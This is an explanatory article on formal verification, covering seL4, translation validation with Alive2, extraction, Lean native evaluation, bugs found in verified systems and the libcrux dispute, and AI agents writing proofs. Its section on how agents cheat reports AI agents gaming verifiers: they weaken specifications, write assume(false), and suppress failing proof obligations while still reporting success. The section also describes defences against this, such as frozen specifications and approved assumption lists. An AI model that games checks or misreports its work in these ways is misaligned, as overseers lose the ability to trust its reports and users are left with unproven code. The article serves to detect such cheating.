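Adding reply capabilities took by far the most proof work of any change for its size. When a program receives a request, seL4 now creates a capability that lets the program reply once, then deletes the capability. Earlier proofs had relied on seL4 creating and deleting capabilities only under controlled conditions. Klein and colleagues had to show that these conditions also held in many new places, and where they didn't, the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole microkernel. The proof work a change requires depends mainly on how many invariants it affects, which is hard to predict from the number of lines of code.

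Until recently, even moving seL4 to a new circuit board could require a proof expert, because the proofs depended on details such as device addresses. The proofs held for only 5 of the 29 supported boards. Klein reports in the seL4 (2025) summit abstracts that more general proofs raised the verified share of Arm boards from 13% to 90% in a year, and one new board needed no proof work.

### Can AI write these proofs?

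*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a small language model trained on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's proofs. Given 660 seL4 theorems, along with relevant definitions and lemmas, the model proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model with Isabelle's own tools. The model suggests one proof step at a time, and the tools repair rejected steps and finish easy parts. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark. General reasoning models failed on an example from seL4, even after several rounds of error messages, because they misused a tactic common in seL4 proofs.

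These results are promising for routine work, and the much larger systems that wrote the Lean proofs of 2026 would probably do better. But people had already stated and proved all of these theorems. Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of their own training data, though the model they started from may have been trained on them, since seL4's proofs are public.

The benchmarks also leave out the part of the work that takes the most effort, deciding what to prove, because they supply the right statement and require only its proof. In the reply-capability change, the team first had to find out which invariants were no longer true and what should replace them.

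## How does a proof about source code reach the running binary?

The 2009 proof of seL4 stops at its C code, but a processor runs machine code. There are three main ways to close this gap.

One way to carry a proof about source code over to the binary is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert, whose proof covers every program it compiles. Another is translation validation, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks each output against its input. The third is extraction. People write a program and prove things about it inside a proof assistant, which then translates it into an ordinary language such as OCaml. An ordinary compiler turns that code into machine code.

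| Route | What the proof covers | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | All programs the compiler accepts | Definitions of the source language and the processor; whatever built the compiler |
| Translation validation | One program, compiled once | The same definitions, and the validator |
| Extraction and an ordinary compiler | The program as written in the proof assistant | The translation, hand-written replacements, the compiler and its runtime |

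Real projects mix these routes. CompCert's developers, for example, obtain the running compiler by extraction.

### Checking one translation at a time

In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each compilation by comparing the compiler's input with its output. Developers who change a verified compiler may have to repair its proof. A validator uses only the input and output, so they can change the compiler freely. In 2000 George Necula built a validator for GCC that compared a program before and after each optimisation pass. It used heuristics, without help from GCC, to work out which parts of the two versions corresponded. Necula tried it on GCC compiling itself and the Linux kernel, and estimated that building such a validator takes about as much work as writing one compiler pass.

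The best-known validator is Alive2, which checks LLVM's optimisations. Compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift translate programs into LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), which LLVM then optimises. Alive2 takes a function before and after optimisation and builds a logical formula that is satisfiable if the new version does something the old one doesn't allow. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for an input that satisfies the formula. If there isn't one, the optimisation was correct for this function, within the limits of what Alive2 models.

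When a compiler replaces one version of a function with another, the new version must refine the old one, but the two don't have to be equivalent. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* gives the example of a function that divides x by y, and a second function that does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. A compiler may replace the first with the second, because LLVM promises nothing about division by zero. It may not replace the second with the first, because the second has a definite result for y = 0 and the first has none.

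### A rewrite that is true for ordinary integers

In LLVM IR, a signed addition can carry a flag called `nsw`, for "no signed wrap". If the flagged addition overflows, its result is poison, a special value that spreads through later arithmetic. Branching on a poison value is undefined behaviour.

One LLVM optimisation turned ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + c) + (b + d), so that a single vector instruction could do the two inner additions at once. For ordinary integers, both expressions always give the same answer. But the numbers here were signed 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Take a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100:

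| Step | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b = 0 | a + c = 200, which overflows: poison |
| 2 | 0 + c = 100 | b + d = −200, which overflows: poison |
| 3 | 100 + d = 0 | poison + poison = poison |

The original returns 0 and the rewritten version returns poison, so the rewrite is wrong. The fix was to leave the flag off the new additions. Without it, they wrap around, so 200 becomes −56, −200 becomes 56, and the sum is 0 again. This always works because wrapping addition is addition modulo 256, where the grouping doesn't matter.

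Ordinary tests could easily miss this bug. Processors usually wrap on overflow, so the faulty version would probably still print 0. The bug can change the program's behaviour when another optimisation relies on the flag, for example by deleting a check that matters only after an overflow.

### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran their tool, Alive2, on LLVM's own tests, about 36,000 of which exercise optimisations of LLVM IR. It reported 121 failures of refinement. Fifteen of these were bugs in Alive2 or tests designed to fail under such a tool. The largest group, 43, involved `undef`, a value that can differ each time the program reads it. The team reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication.

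A typical LLVM test only searches the optimised code for a pattern, such as a shift instruction in place of a division. Alive2 checks every input, and it found bugs in LLVM while LLVM was passing these tests.

Some failures came from disagreement about what LLVM IR means. Its specification is written in English and was vague about how `select`, which picks one of two values, should treat poison. It allowed at least five readings, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. LLVM could therefore miscompile a program that went through several of these parts, even if each was correct by its own reading. Lopes and colleagues had to get LLVM's developers to agree on one reading before anyone could say which optimisations were wrong.

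Alive2 is much weaker than a compiler proof. It copies a loop's body a fixed number of times and ignores any later iterations. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 known bugs and it missed seven, one of them in a loop that runs about 65,000 times. On SQLite, a widely used database program, it compared about 12,200 pairs of functions and verified only 2,314. More than 7,500 pairs used features it didn't support, and it ran out of time on another 2,102. Users also have to trust its 23,000 lines of C++ and Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs.

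These limits matter less to someone looking for bugs than to someone who needs a guarantee. A validator that can't check most functions can still find a real error in one of the others, but it can't show that a whole program is safe.

Alive2 also stops at LLVM IR, and about a million more lines of C++ turn that into machine code. Berger, Briles and colleagues extended the check to assembly code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones, in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (2025). Their tool translates the assembly back into LLVM IR and has Alive2 compare the result with the original IR. They found 46 new bugs that made LLVM produce wrong code.

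One of these bugs was in code that replaces a single byte of a 16-byte vector in memory. If a program tries to replace byte 20, which doesn't exist, LLVM's rules make the new vector poison. The compiled program may then store any values in the vector's 16 bytes, but it may not change other memory. The machine code LLVM generated wrote to byte 20 anyway, outside the vector. An attacker who controlled the index might have been able to use this to overwrite other data. LLVM now reduces the index modulo 16, so the program changes byte 4 instead, which is inside the vector.

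### From seL4's C code to its binary

In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein used translation validation to extend seL4's proof from 9,500 lines of C to 11,736 machine instructions (*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*). They had tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, but weren't satisfied because CompCert's definition of C might not match the one in seL4's proof, especially where an operating system deliberately breaks the rules of C.

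They used GCC instead and checked what it produced:

1. They started from the Isabelle description of the C code that seL4's existing proof is about, and converted it into a graph of simple steps.
2. A tool in HOL4 read the machine code and turned each function into a mathematical one. It also proved, from a formal model of the ARM processor, that the two agree.
3. They converted these functions into graphs as well. Two SMT solvers then compared the graphs, one function at a time.

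For example, a small C function returns `(i + j) / 2` for two unsigned 32-bit numbers. GCC compiled it to three instructions, which add two registers, shift the result right by one bit, and return. The HOL4 tool turns the instructions into `(r1 + r0) >>> 1`. The comparison then has to show that dividing by 2 and shifting right by one bit give the same result for every possible input.

Loops need induction, so the tool looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the machine-code loop that the two runs reach together on each iteration, and shows that the variables match every time. GCC can rearrange a loop so thoroughly that no such pair exists.

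| | GCC at level 1 | GCC at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not attempted to the end | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Of the 26 functions the proof did not cover at GCC's optimisation level 1, 21 controlled the hardware directly, and seL4's earlier proof had not covered those either. Three others were start-up functions with nested loops, and two belonged to an optional fast route for messages. At level 2, GCC copied the hardware functions into many others, so the proof could not cover those either. Level 2 was seL4's normal setting, so users who wanted the stronger guarantee had to accept system calls 15–20% slower.

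Sewell and colleagues also had to change seL4's source code in a few places. For instance, they fixed some data types at 32 bits because the code had left their size up to GCC.

The validation found no bugs in GCC, but it found small mismatches between how GCC and Isabelle interpret C. GCC assumes that a program never treats the same piece of memory as two incompatible types at once. seL4's proof hadn't accounted for this rule, and the function that fills newly allocated memory breaks it. The validation showed that GCC had not produced wrong code as a result.

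One advantage over a verified compiler is that neither GCC nor Isabelle's description of C has to follow the C standard, as long as the two agree about this program. The guarantee holds only for this binary, though, and another compiler version may need changes to the tool. Sewell and colleagues had to adjust theirs each time they switched versions of GCC.

They still had to trust the ARM model, the comparison tool and the SMT solvers, and they had no proof for the step that turned the HOL4 functions into graphs. A follow-up, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014), aimed to repeat the result with more dependable tools, because the first version relied on highly optimised solvers.

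### Extraction from a proof assistant

Extraction avoids C. The *Extract* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* uses an insertion sort written in Rocq, where people can prove that it sorts correctly. Rocq then translates the program into OCaml. It can also translate programs into Haskell and Scheme, according to Filliâtre and Letouzey's *Program extraction*.

Extraction removes the proofs, since a running program doesn't need them. Suppose a Rocq function `head` takes a list and a proof that the list isn't empty, and returns the first element. The OCaml version takes only the list. Nobody can call `head` on an empty list in Rocq, because the proof would be missing, but hand-written OCaml code can call the extracted version on one, and the program will stop with an error.

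Translating types causes more trouble. Rocq builds natural numbers from nested successors, as Lean does, so a faithful translation to OCaml stores the number one million as a million nested objects. Users often tell Rocq to use OCaml's built-in integers instead. On a 64-bit computer, the largest built-in integer is 4,611,686,018,427,387,903, and adding 1 to it gives a negative number. The Rocq theorem that n + 1 is greater than n then doesn't hold for the running program.

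Users can also replace individual functions with hand-written code. In Rocq, as in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, but OCaml's subtraction gives −1, so the replacement has to return 0 whenever the result would be negative. Rocq doesn't check that a replacement behaves like the original.

Isabelle's code generator produces Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala. Functions in Isabelle's logic don't take proofs as arguments, so the generator has no proofs to remove. It works from proved equations, so a user can define a function in a simple but slow way, prove that a faster version gives the same results, and generate code from the faster one. But users can also supply hand-written code without a proof.

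Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so it compiles the same definitions that people prove things about. The compiler removes proofs, uses fast built-in numbers, and can replace some definitions with others. Only some of these replacements are proved equal to the originals. The `csimp` attribute makes the compiler use a different definition, but only if a theorem proves the two equal. Lean 4.34.0 uses it for the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", which now have one definition that is fast in the kernel and another for the compiler. Two other attributes, `implemented_by` and `extern`, require no such theorem.

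### Proving the translation itself

*Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, 2024) presents a new extraction program for Rocq, proved correct in Rocq. The program builds on MetaRocq's verified method for removing types and proofs, and it outputs Malfunction, a language close to one that the OCaml compiler uses internally. Unlike OCaml, Malfunction has a formal definition.

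According to the announcement *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the theorem covers closed programs that use no axioms and produce simple data, such as a Boolean or a list of numbers. `sort [3, 1, 2]` is one example. Such programs can use other functions internally without restriction. But Forster and colleagues show that even simple exchanges of functions with hand-written OCaml can give wrong results or crash the program. OCaml code may keep hidden state or throw exceptions, which Rocq functions never do.

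Users still have to trust the Malfunction and OCaml compilers. According to MetaRocq's documentation, the translation of definitions for infinite data has no proof yet.

CakeML also removes the need to trust an ordinary compiler. It is a language similar to OCaml, and Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens first presented its verified compiler in 2014. One tool translates HOL4 functions into CakeML and proves each translation correct. The compiler then turns the CakeML program into machine code. Together, the theorems show that the machine code behaves as the HOL4 function specifies, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

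The CakeML team also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, so the theorem covers the compiler's machine code. CompCert lacks this guarantee for its own binary, because the OCaml compiler builds it. In 2018 Lars Hupel and Tobias Nipkow published a verified translation from Isabelle to CakeML. CakeML users still have to trust the same things as users of Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that relies on CakeML. They also have to write their programs in a language with automatic memory management, which would not suit a microkernel like seL4.

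### When a proof relies on compiled code

Native evaluation reverses the order described so far, in which the proof comes before the compiled program. If a Lean proof depends on a long calculation, the author can run the calculation as compiled code and add the result to the proof as an axiom. This can be far faster than calculating in the kernel, but the reader then has to trust the compiler too.

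Up to version 4.28, all such proofs listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so a reader can see which results came from compiled code. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, where the replaced functions are a fixed set that people have vetted. Outside those tactics, any function whose compiled version differs from its definition can lead to a false proof. External checkers can't repeat the calculation because they don't have Lean's compiler.

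Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, exploited such a difference. The function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` cuts a piece out of a string. The trick was to ask for a one-byte piece at an enormously high position, far past the end of the string:

1. By the function's logical definition, the piece is empty. Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
2. The compiled version returns the whole original string, "a truly marvelous proof". Native evaluation therefore "proves" that the piece is this string.
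3. Both results are about the same piece, so the empty string equals a string that isn't empty.
4. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom, which `#print axioms` lists. Comparator would reject the proof unless the recipient had allowed that axiom. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report, and the two versions of the function matched again five days after the report.

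For proofs, refusing native evaluation from strangers avoids this problem. Verified programs can't avoid it this way, because they have to run as compiled code. Before the fix, someone could have proved that a Lean program never returns more than one byte from such a call. The proof would have been valid without any extra axiom, but the program could still have returned the whole string. `#print axioms` doesn't warn about a mismatch that only appears when the program runs.

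### AI-written translations and proofs

Language models now write many of the translations that need checking, and no one can prove a language model correct the way Leroy proved CompCert correct. Translation validation suits their output because it doesn't depend on how the translation was made. Models can also write the proofs, which lets validators check translations that SMT solvers can't verify alone.

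*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called Trivet on 148 LLVM optimisations, half of them wrong. Trivet splits each problem into cases and proves the routine ones automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the remaining proofs or proposes an input that shows the optimisation is wrong, and Lean's kernel checks the result either way. Trivet proved all 74 correct optimisations and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones.

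One of Trivet's proofs shows that (x / y) · y is never greater than x for unsigned integers. Alive2 had not finished the 32-bit case after two hours, because its solver breaks multiplication and division down into individual bits. Trivet took less than six minutes. It can also prove an optimisation correct for every integer size at once and, in simple loops, for any number of iterations. On easy problems, Alive2 took under a second, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. Trivet doesn't yet support memory operations or floating-point numbers.

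Many companies want to move old C code to Rust, which prevents most memory errors. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had an OpenAI model translate 519 small C programs into Rust. They compiled both versions of each program to LLVM IR and asked AI agents to prove in Rocq that the Rust version refines the C version.

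The agents proved 486 translations correct, for all permitted inputs and any number of loop iterations. They reported counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven. A proof or counterexample took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, though one program with three nested loops cost $44.31.

Only three of the 26 counterexamples were real errors. In one, the C program stored the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length was 3, so the C program processed three characters and stopped. The Rust version also allocated space for three characters, but then went through the whole string and crashed. A test suite is unlikely to include a string of more than four billion characters.

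The other 23 were false alarms caused by working at the level of LLVM IR. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined in C, so a translation may do anything in that case. In the LLVM IR that Clang produced, however, the addition wrapped around, and the agents correctly reported that the Rust version behaved differently. A person has to check the C code to see that the difference doesn't matter.

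The programs averaged 13 lines, and Kim and colleagues chose the permitted inputs for each by hand. They also tried a 312-line image library, where the proof for reading files took 12.6 hours and the one for writing them took 7. Rocq's kernel checks every proof, but users must also trust the formal definition of LLVM IR and hand-written descriptions of about a hundred library functions and built-in operations. The proof ends at LLVM IR, so a bug like the out-of-bounds write that Berger and colleagues found could still get into the finished Rust program.

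## Where do bugs turn up in software that has been proved correct?

Bugs in software that has been proved correct mostly turn up in the code and assumptions around the proof. CompCert's known bugs were mainly in unverified code and descriptions of processors, and seL4's were in unverified configurations, boot code and assumptions about hardware. Expert teams spent years on both projects, and younger, less polished systems show more ways for a proof to miss a bug.

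### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and has to keep working when computers crash or messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several servers. Chapar stores data and is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the request. Verdi and Chapar use Rocq, and IronFleet uses Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier relies on the solver Z3.

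Fonseca and colleagues read the code of several verified distributed systems, tested the servers with duplicated packets and failed disk operations, and checked whether bugs in one system also affected the others. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the layer that connects verified code to the network and disk, two in specifications and three in verification tools.

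Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data so that it could recover after a crash. One of these bugs made it erase the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. This could break Chapar's promise:

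1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers A's first message again. A server applies it again, which restores "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply", looks for the request, and finds "NA".

One crash happened inside code extracted from a verified Rocq function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. Rocq's logic does not model stack memory, so the proof could not rule out this crash.

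The specification bugs did no immediate harm. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property.

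The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, which ran Dafny on each of IronFleet's files. Dafny printed the number of errors, then a second message if the prover had crashed, but NuBuild read only the first message. The prover, Z3, couldn't start because the copy supplied with IronFleet was packaged with incompatible libraries. Together, the two faults made NuBuild accept every program, including one that asserted False.

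For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because three of these systems are far larger than the verified prototypes and all four have been used much more. Still, experienced programmers keep making protocol mistakes that the verified systems seem to avoid. A proof of the protocol alone would not cover the other 98% or so of the reported bugs, which were mainly in storage and management tools.

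### Fuzzing lean-zip

lean-zip is a compression library in Lean. Kim Morrison built it with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk from March, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems says that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

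*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library in April. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early, then asked it to find vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that try many altered inputs and watch for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs.

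One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems proved about it. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean up to that point. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, calculating the sum with 64-bit numbers. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. Data from a file could then run far past those bytes and overwrite whatever came next in memory.

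The fuzzers found nothing in the proved code, but this is weak evidence for the proofs because the fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors. Lean manages memory automatically, so an unverified Lean program would also have few memory errors. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. The blogger didn't run the same attack on an unverified compression library for comparison.

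### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a company in Paris, develops libcrux, a cryptographic library, and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. In January 2024, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues described in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* how they had proved libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM free of crashes and functionally correct. ML-KEM is a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

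On 5 February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software published *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), which attacked Cryspen for advertising "the highest level of assurance". The consultancy also published several vulnerabilities. The most serious was in hpke-rs, in code that no proof covered. The library must combine each message with a number that never repeats. According to OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026), it derived this number from a 32-bit counter that silently returned to 0 after 2³² messages, or about 4.3 billion. With one common cipher, a repeat lets an attacker forge messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

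Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), arguing that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the verified parts and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. libcrux was still in pre-release, and Cryspen had not yet verified all of it. Bhargavan cited HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years its developers had twice found bugs in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" in libcrux.

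Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) presents three errors in response. The first is in the specification of a step that multiplies a number x by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. Integer division rounds down, so the usual trick is to add half the divisor first. For x = 1 and d = 4, the divisor is 16:

- The standard requires (3329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208.
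- Cryspen's specification had (3329 + 1664) / 16, which rounds down to 312.

The first error was adding 1664, a number apparently copied from the reverse step. That step divides by 3329, so the right number to add there is half of 3329, rounded down to 1664. The second error was a missing conversion, so the specification added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third was a lemma that 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in a single bit.

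In the first two cases the running code was correct and the specification was wrong. An attempt to prove that they matched should have failed, but nobody had tried. Cryspen's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. Symbolic Software says that a table in Cryspen's documentation still listed them as verified, and that none of the project's automated checks turned on full verification. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any change. Both accounts can be true only if "reverify" includes runs that skip some proofs.

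Bhargavan's claim about verified code may be true in a narrow sense, because a module with a skipped proof isn't verified. But then the table was wrong about which code had a proof, and it misled customers who relied on it.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the affair, raises the count to thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi reports the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ greatly in how they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

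Both companies have a commercial interest. Cryspen sells high-assurance software, while Symbolic Software sells audits and announced a competitor to hpke-rs in *hpke-ng* (2026). Symbolic Software says Bhargavan wrote both faulty specifications, and accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and quietly copying its fixes. Cryspen's advisories from 12 and 13 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) and *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), do name Nadim Kobeissi as the first to report several of the flaws. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later admitted, "we did not do great with these advisories". Readers can redo the arithmetic to check the rounding error without trusting either company.

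### Six causes

| Cause | Examples | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | IronFleet's specification doesn't require servers to carry out a repeated request only once, although they do | Removing a feature from the code to see whether the proof still passes |
| Wrong specification | libcrux's rounding error | Calculating known values with the specification |
| False assumption about the environment | Chapar's reliable network | Duplicating and dropping messages in tests |
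| Unverified surrounding code | Verdi's snapshots, lean-zip's archive reader, the counter in hpke-rs | Ordinary tests and code review |
| Compiler or runtime | Lean's 23-byte memory block, Verdi's stack | Fuzzing the compiled program |
| Proof never checked | NuBuild, libcrux's skipped modules | Submitting a false claim to see whether the build fails |

Most of these tests are cheap. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools along these lines that detects 13 of their 16 bugs.

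They also explain why verified code holds up so well. It can violate its specification's intent only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has another that hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough in the unverified parts. libcrux's specification had two serious errors, but the code didn't have matching ones.

### Verified code from AI agents

AI agents are now good at filling gaps in proofs. In the DafnyBench benchmark, an agent gets 782 Dafny programs without the hints that the verifier needs and has to restore those hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single model. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for a system that repeatedly repairs its own attempts.

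Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects in Lean with fixed specifications and asked for both the code and the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, finished 27 projects within the 90-minute limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but the ones it missed were often the hardest, and the code for any of them could have a bug. Newer models would probably do better.

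People wrote or approved the specifications in Vero, but when the model also supplies the specification, the verifier's approval can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an earlier team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 small programming problems ten times each. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what a function's result must satisfy. For those programs, Dafny had checked such things as whether they always stop, but not whether they give the right answer. Only 1,270 of the programs passed a strict set of tests, so at least 355 "verified" programs failed.

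The model wasn't cheating here. The example in the earlier team's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model followed it.

Requiring a postcondition helps, but the postcondition can still be too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 124 of its 1,080 fully verified solutions to one set of problems failed hidden tests, and so did 229 of 1,545 for another set. Errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests, could also explain some of these failures.

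The specifications were also checked, partly by testing whether they would accept wrong answers. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had a complete proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed this check.

### How agents cheat, and how to catch them

An agent that can't prove a claim can get past the verifier more easily by weakening the specification until the proof is trivial, or by telling the verifier to assume the claim. Programmers use `assume` statements to set a difficult step aside for later. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites two reported cases in which AI used assumptions to get past the verifier. A coding agent in industry used one to suppress failing proof obligations and still reported success. A model in an academic project learned to write `assume(false)`, which makes the rest of the proof pass too.

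Strong models take such shortcuts too. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished in Vero, the grader rejected 14% because it detected cheating. Weaker agents mostly left their unfinished specifications blank.

Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had legitimately replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The new code was correct but less efficient, and the specifications didn't mention speed. An agent may sacrifice anything the specification leaves out, so people who care about speed, memory use or readability have to ask for them separately.

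**Frozen specifications** stop an agent from changing the requirements its work is checked against. Vero's grader takes only the parts that the agent may write and inserts them into a fresh copy of the project, so the agent's changes to the specification have no effect.

Any mistakes in a specification stay there once it is frozen. Vero therefore lets agents submit a formal proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. Such proofs exposed several errors while Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, but they can't expose a specification that is satisfiable but wrong. If Cryspen had frozen its faulty rounding formula and asked an agent for matching code, the agent could have written code that returns 312 instead of 208, along with a valid proof that the code matches the formula.

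A program can catch unapproved assumptions by listing every assumption, added axiom and skipped proof in the code, and rejecting the code if that list differs from one that people have approved. Vero permits only approved axioms, and Philipp's system, in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, keeps an approved list for each component. The program has to generate its list from the code and build settings, because a table that people update by hand can become wrong, as Cryspen's apparently did.

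Some tricks add no assumptions. In Lean, an agent can use the `implemented_by` attribute to give a function one definition for proofs and another for the compiled program. Vero looks for this with fixed rules and a language model that reviews the agent's definitions. A list of assumptions also leaves out any that don't appear in the code or settings. For example, nobody working on Verdi had written down the assumption that its servers would never run out of stack memory.

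## How can a SAT solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" be checked?

Dafny, Alive2 and the tool that compared seL4's binary with its C code all depend on solvers to show that no input makes a program fail or makes two versions of it differ. SAT solvers are the simplest solvers that can do this, because every variable in their formulas is either true or false. SMT solvers combine a SAT solver with arithmetic and other theories.

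A SAT solver usually receives its formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables, some of them negated, with "or". An assignment of true and false satisfies the formula if it makes at least one part of every clause true. Here is a formula with four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Without clause 4, a solver answers "satisfiable" and supplies an assignment in which x and y are both true. Anyone can substitute these values and see that every clause has a true part. This check takes one pass through the formula, however long the solver ran, and a bug in the solver can't affect it.

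With all four clauses, the formula is unsatisfiable, so the solver has no satisfying assignment to give as evidence. Someone can still check this answer by testing the four combinations of x and y by hand, but a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The solver therefore has to supply a certificate that a simpler program can check.

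### Refuting the four clauses

While it searches, a solver learns new clauses that follow from the old ones. The certificate lists these clauses and ends with the empty clause, which contains no variables, so no assignment can make it true. If every listed clause follows from the original formula and the clauses before it, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Checkers test each new clause by unit propagation, the rule that if all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part must be true. In reverse unit propagation (RUP), the checker sets every part of the new clause to false and applies this rule until every part of some earlier clause is false. This contradiction shows that the new clause must be true whenever the earlier ones are.

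Philipp refutes the four clauses by adding two more. The first new clause is just x:

1. Set x to false.
2. Clause 1 is x ∨ y, so y must be true.
3. Clause 2 is x ∨ ¬y, and both parts are now false. The checker accepts x as clause 5.

The second new clause is the empty one, so there is nothing to set to false:

1. Clause 5 makes x true.
2. Clause 3 is ¬x ∨ y, so y must be true.
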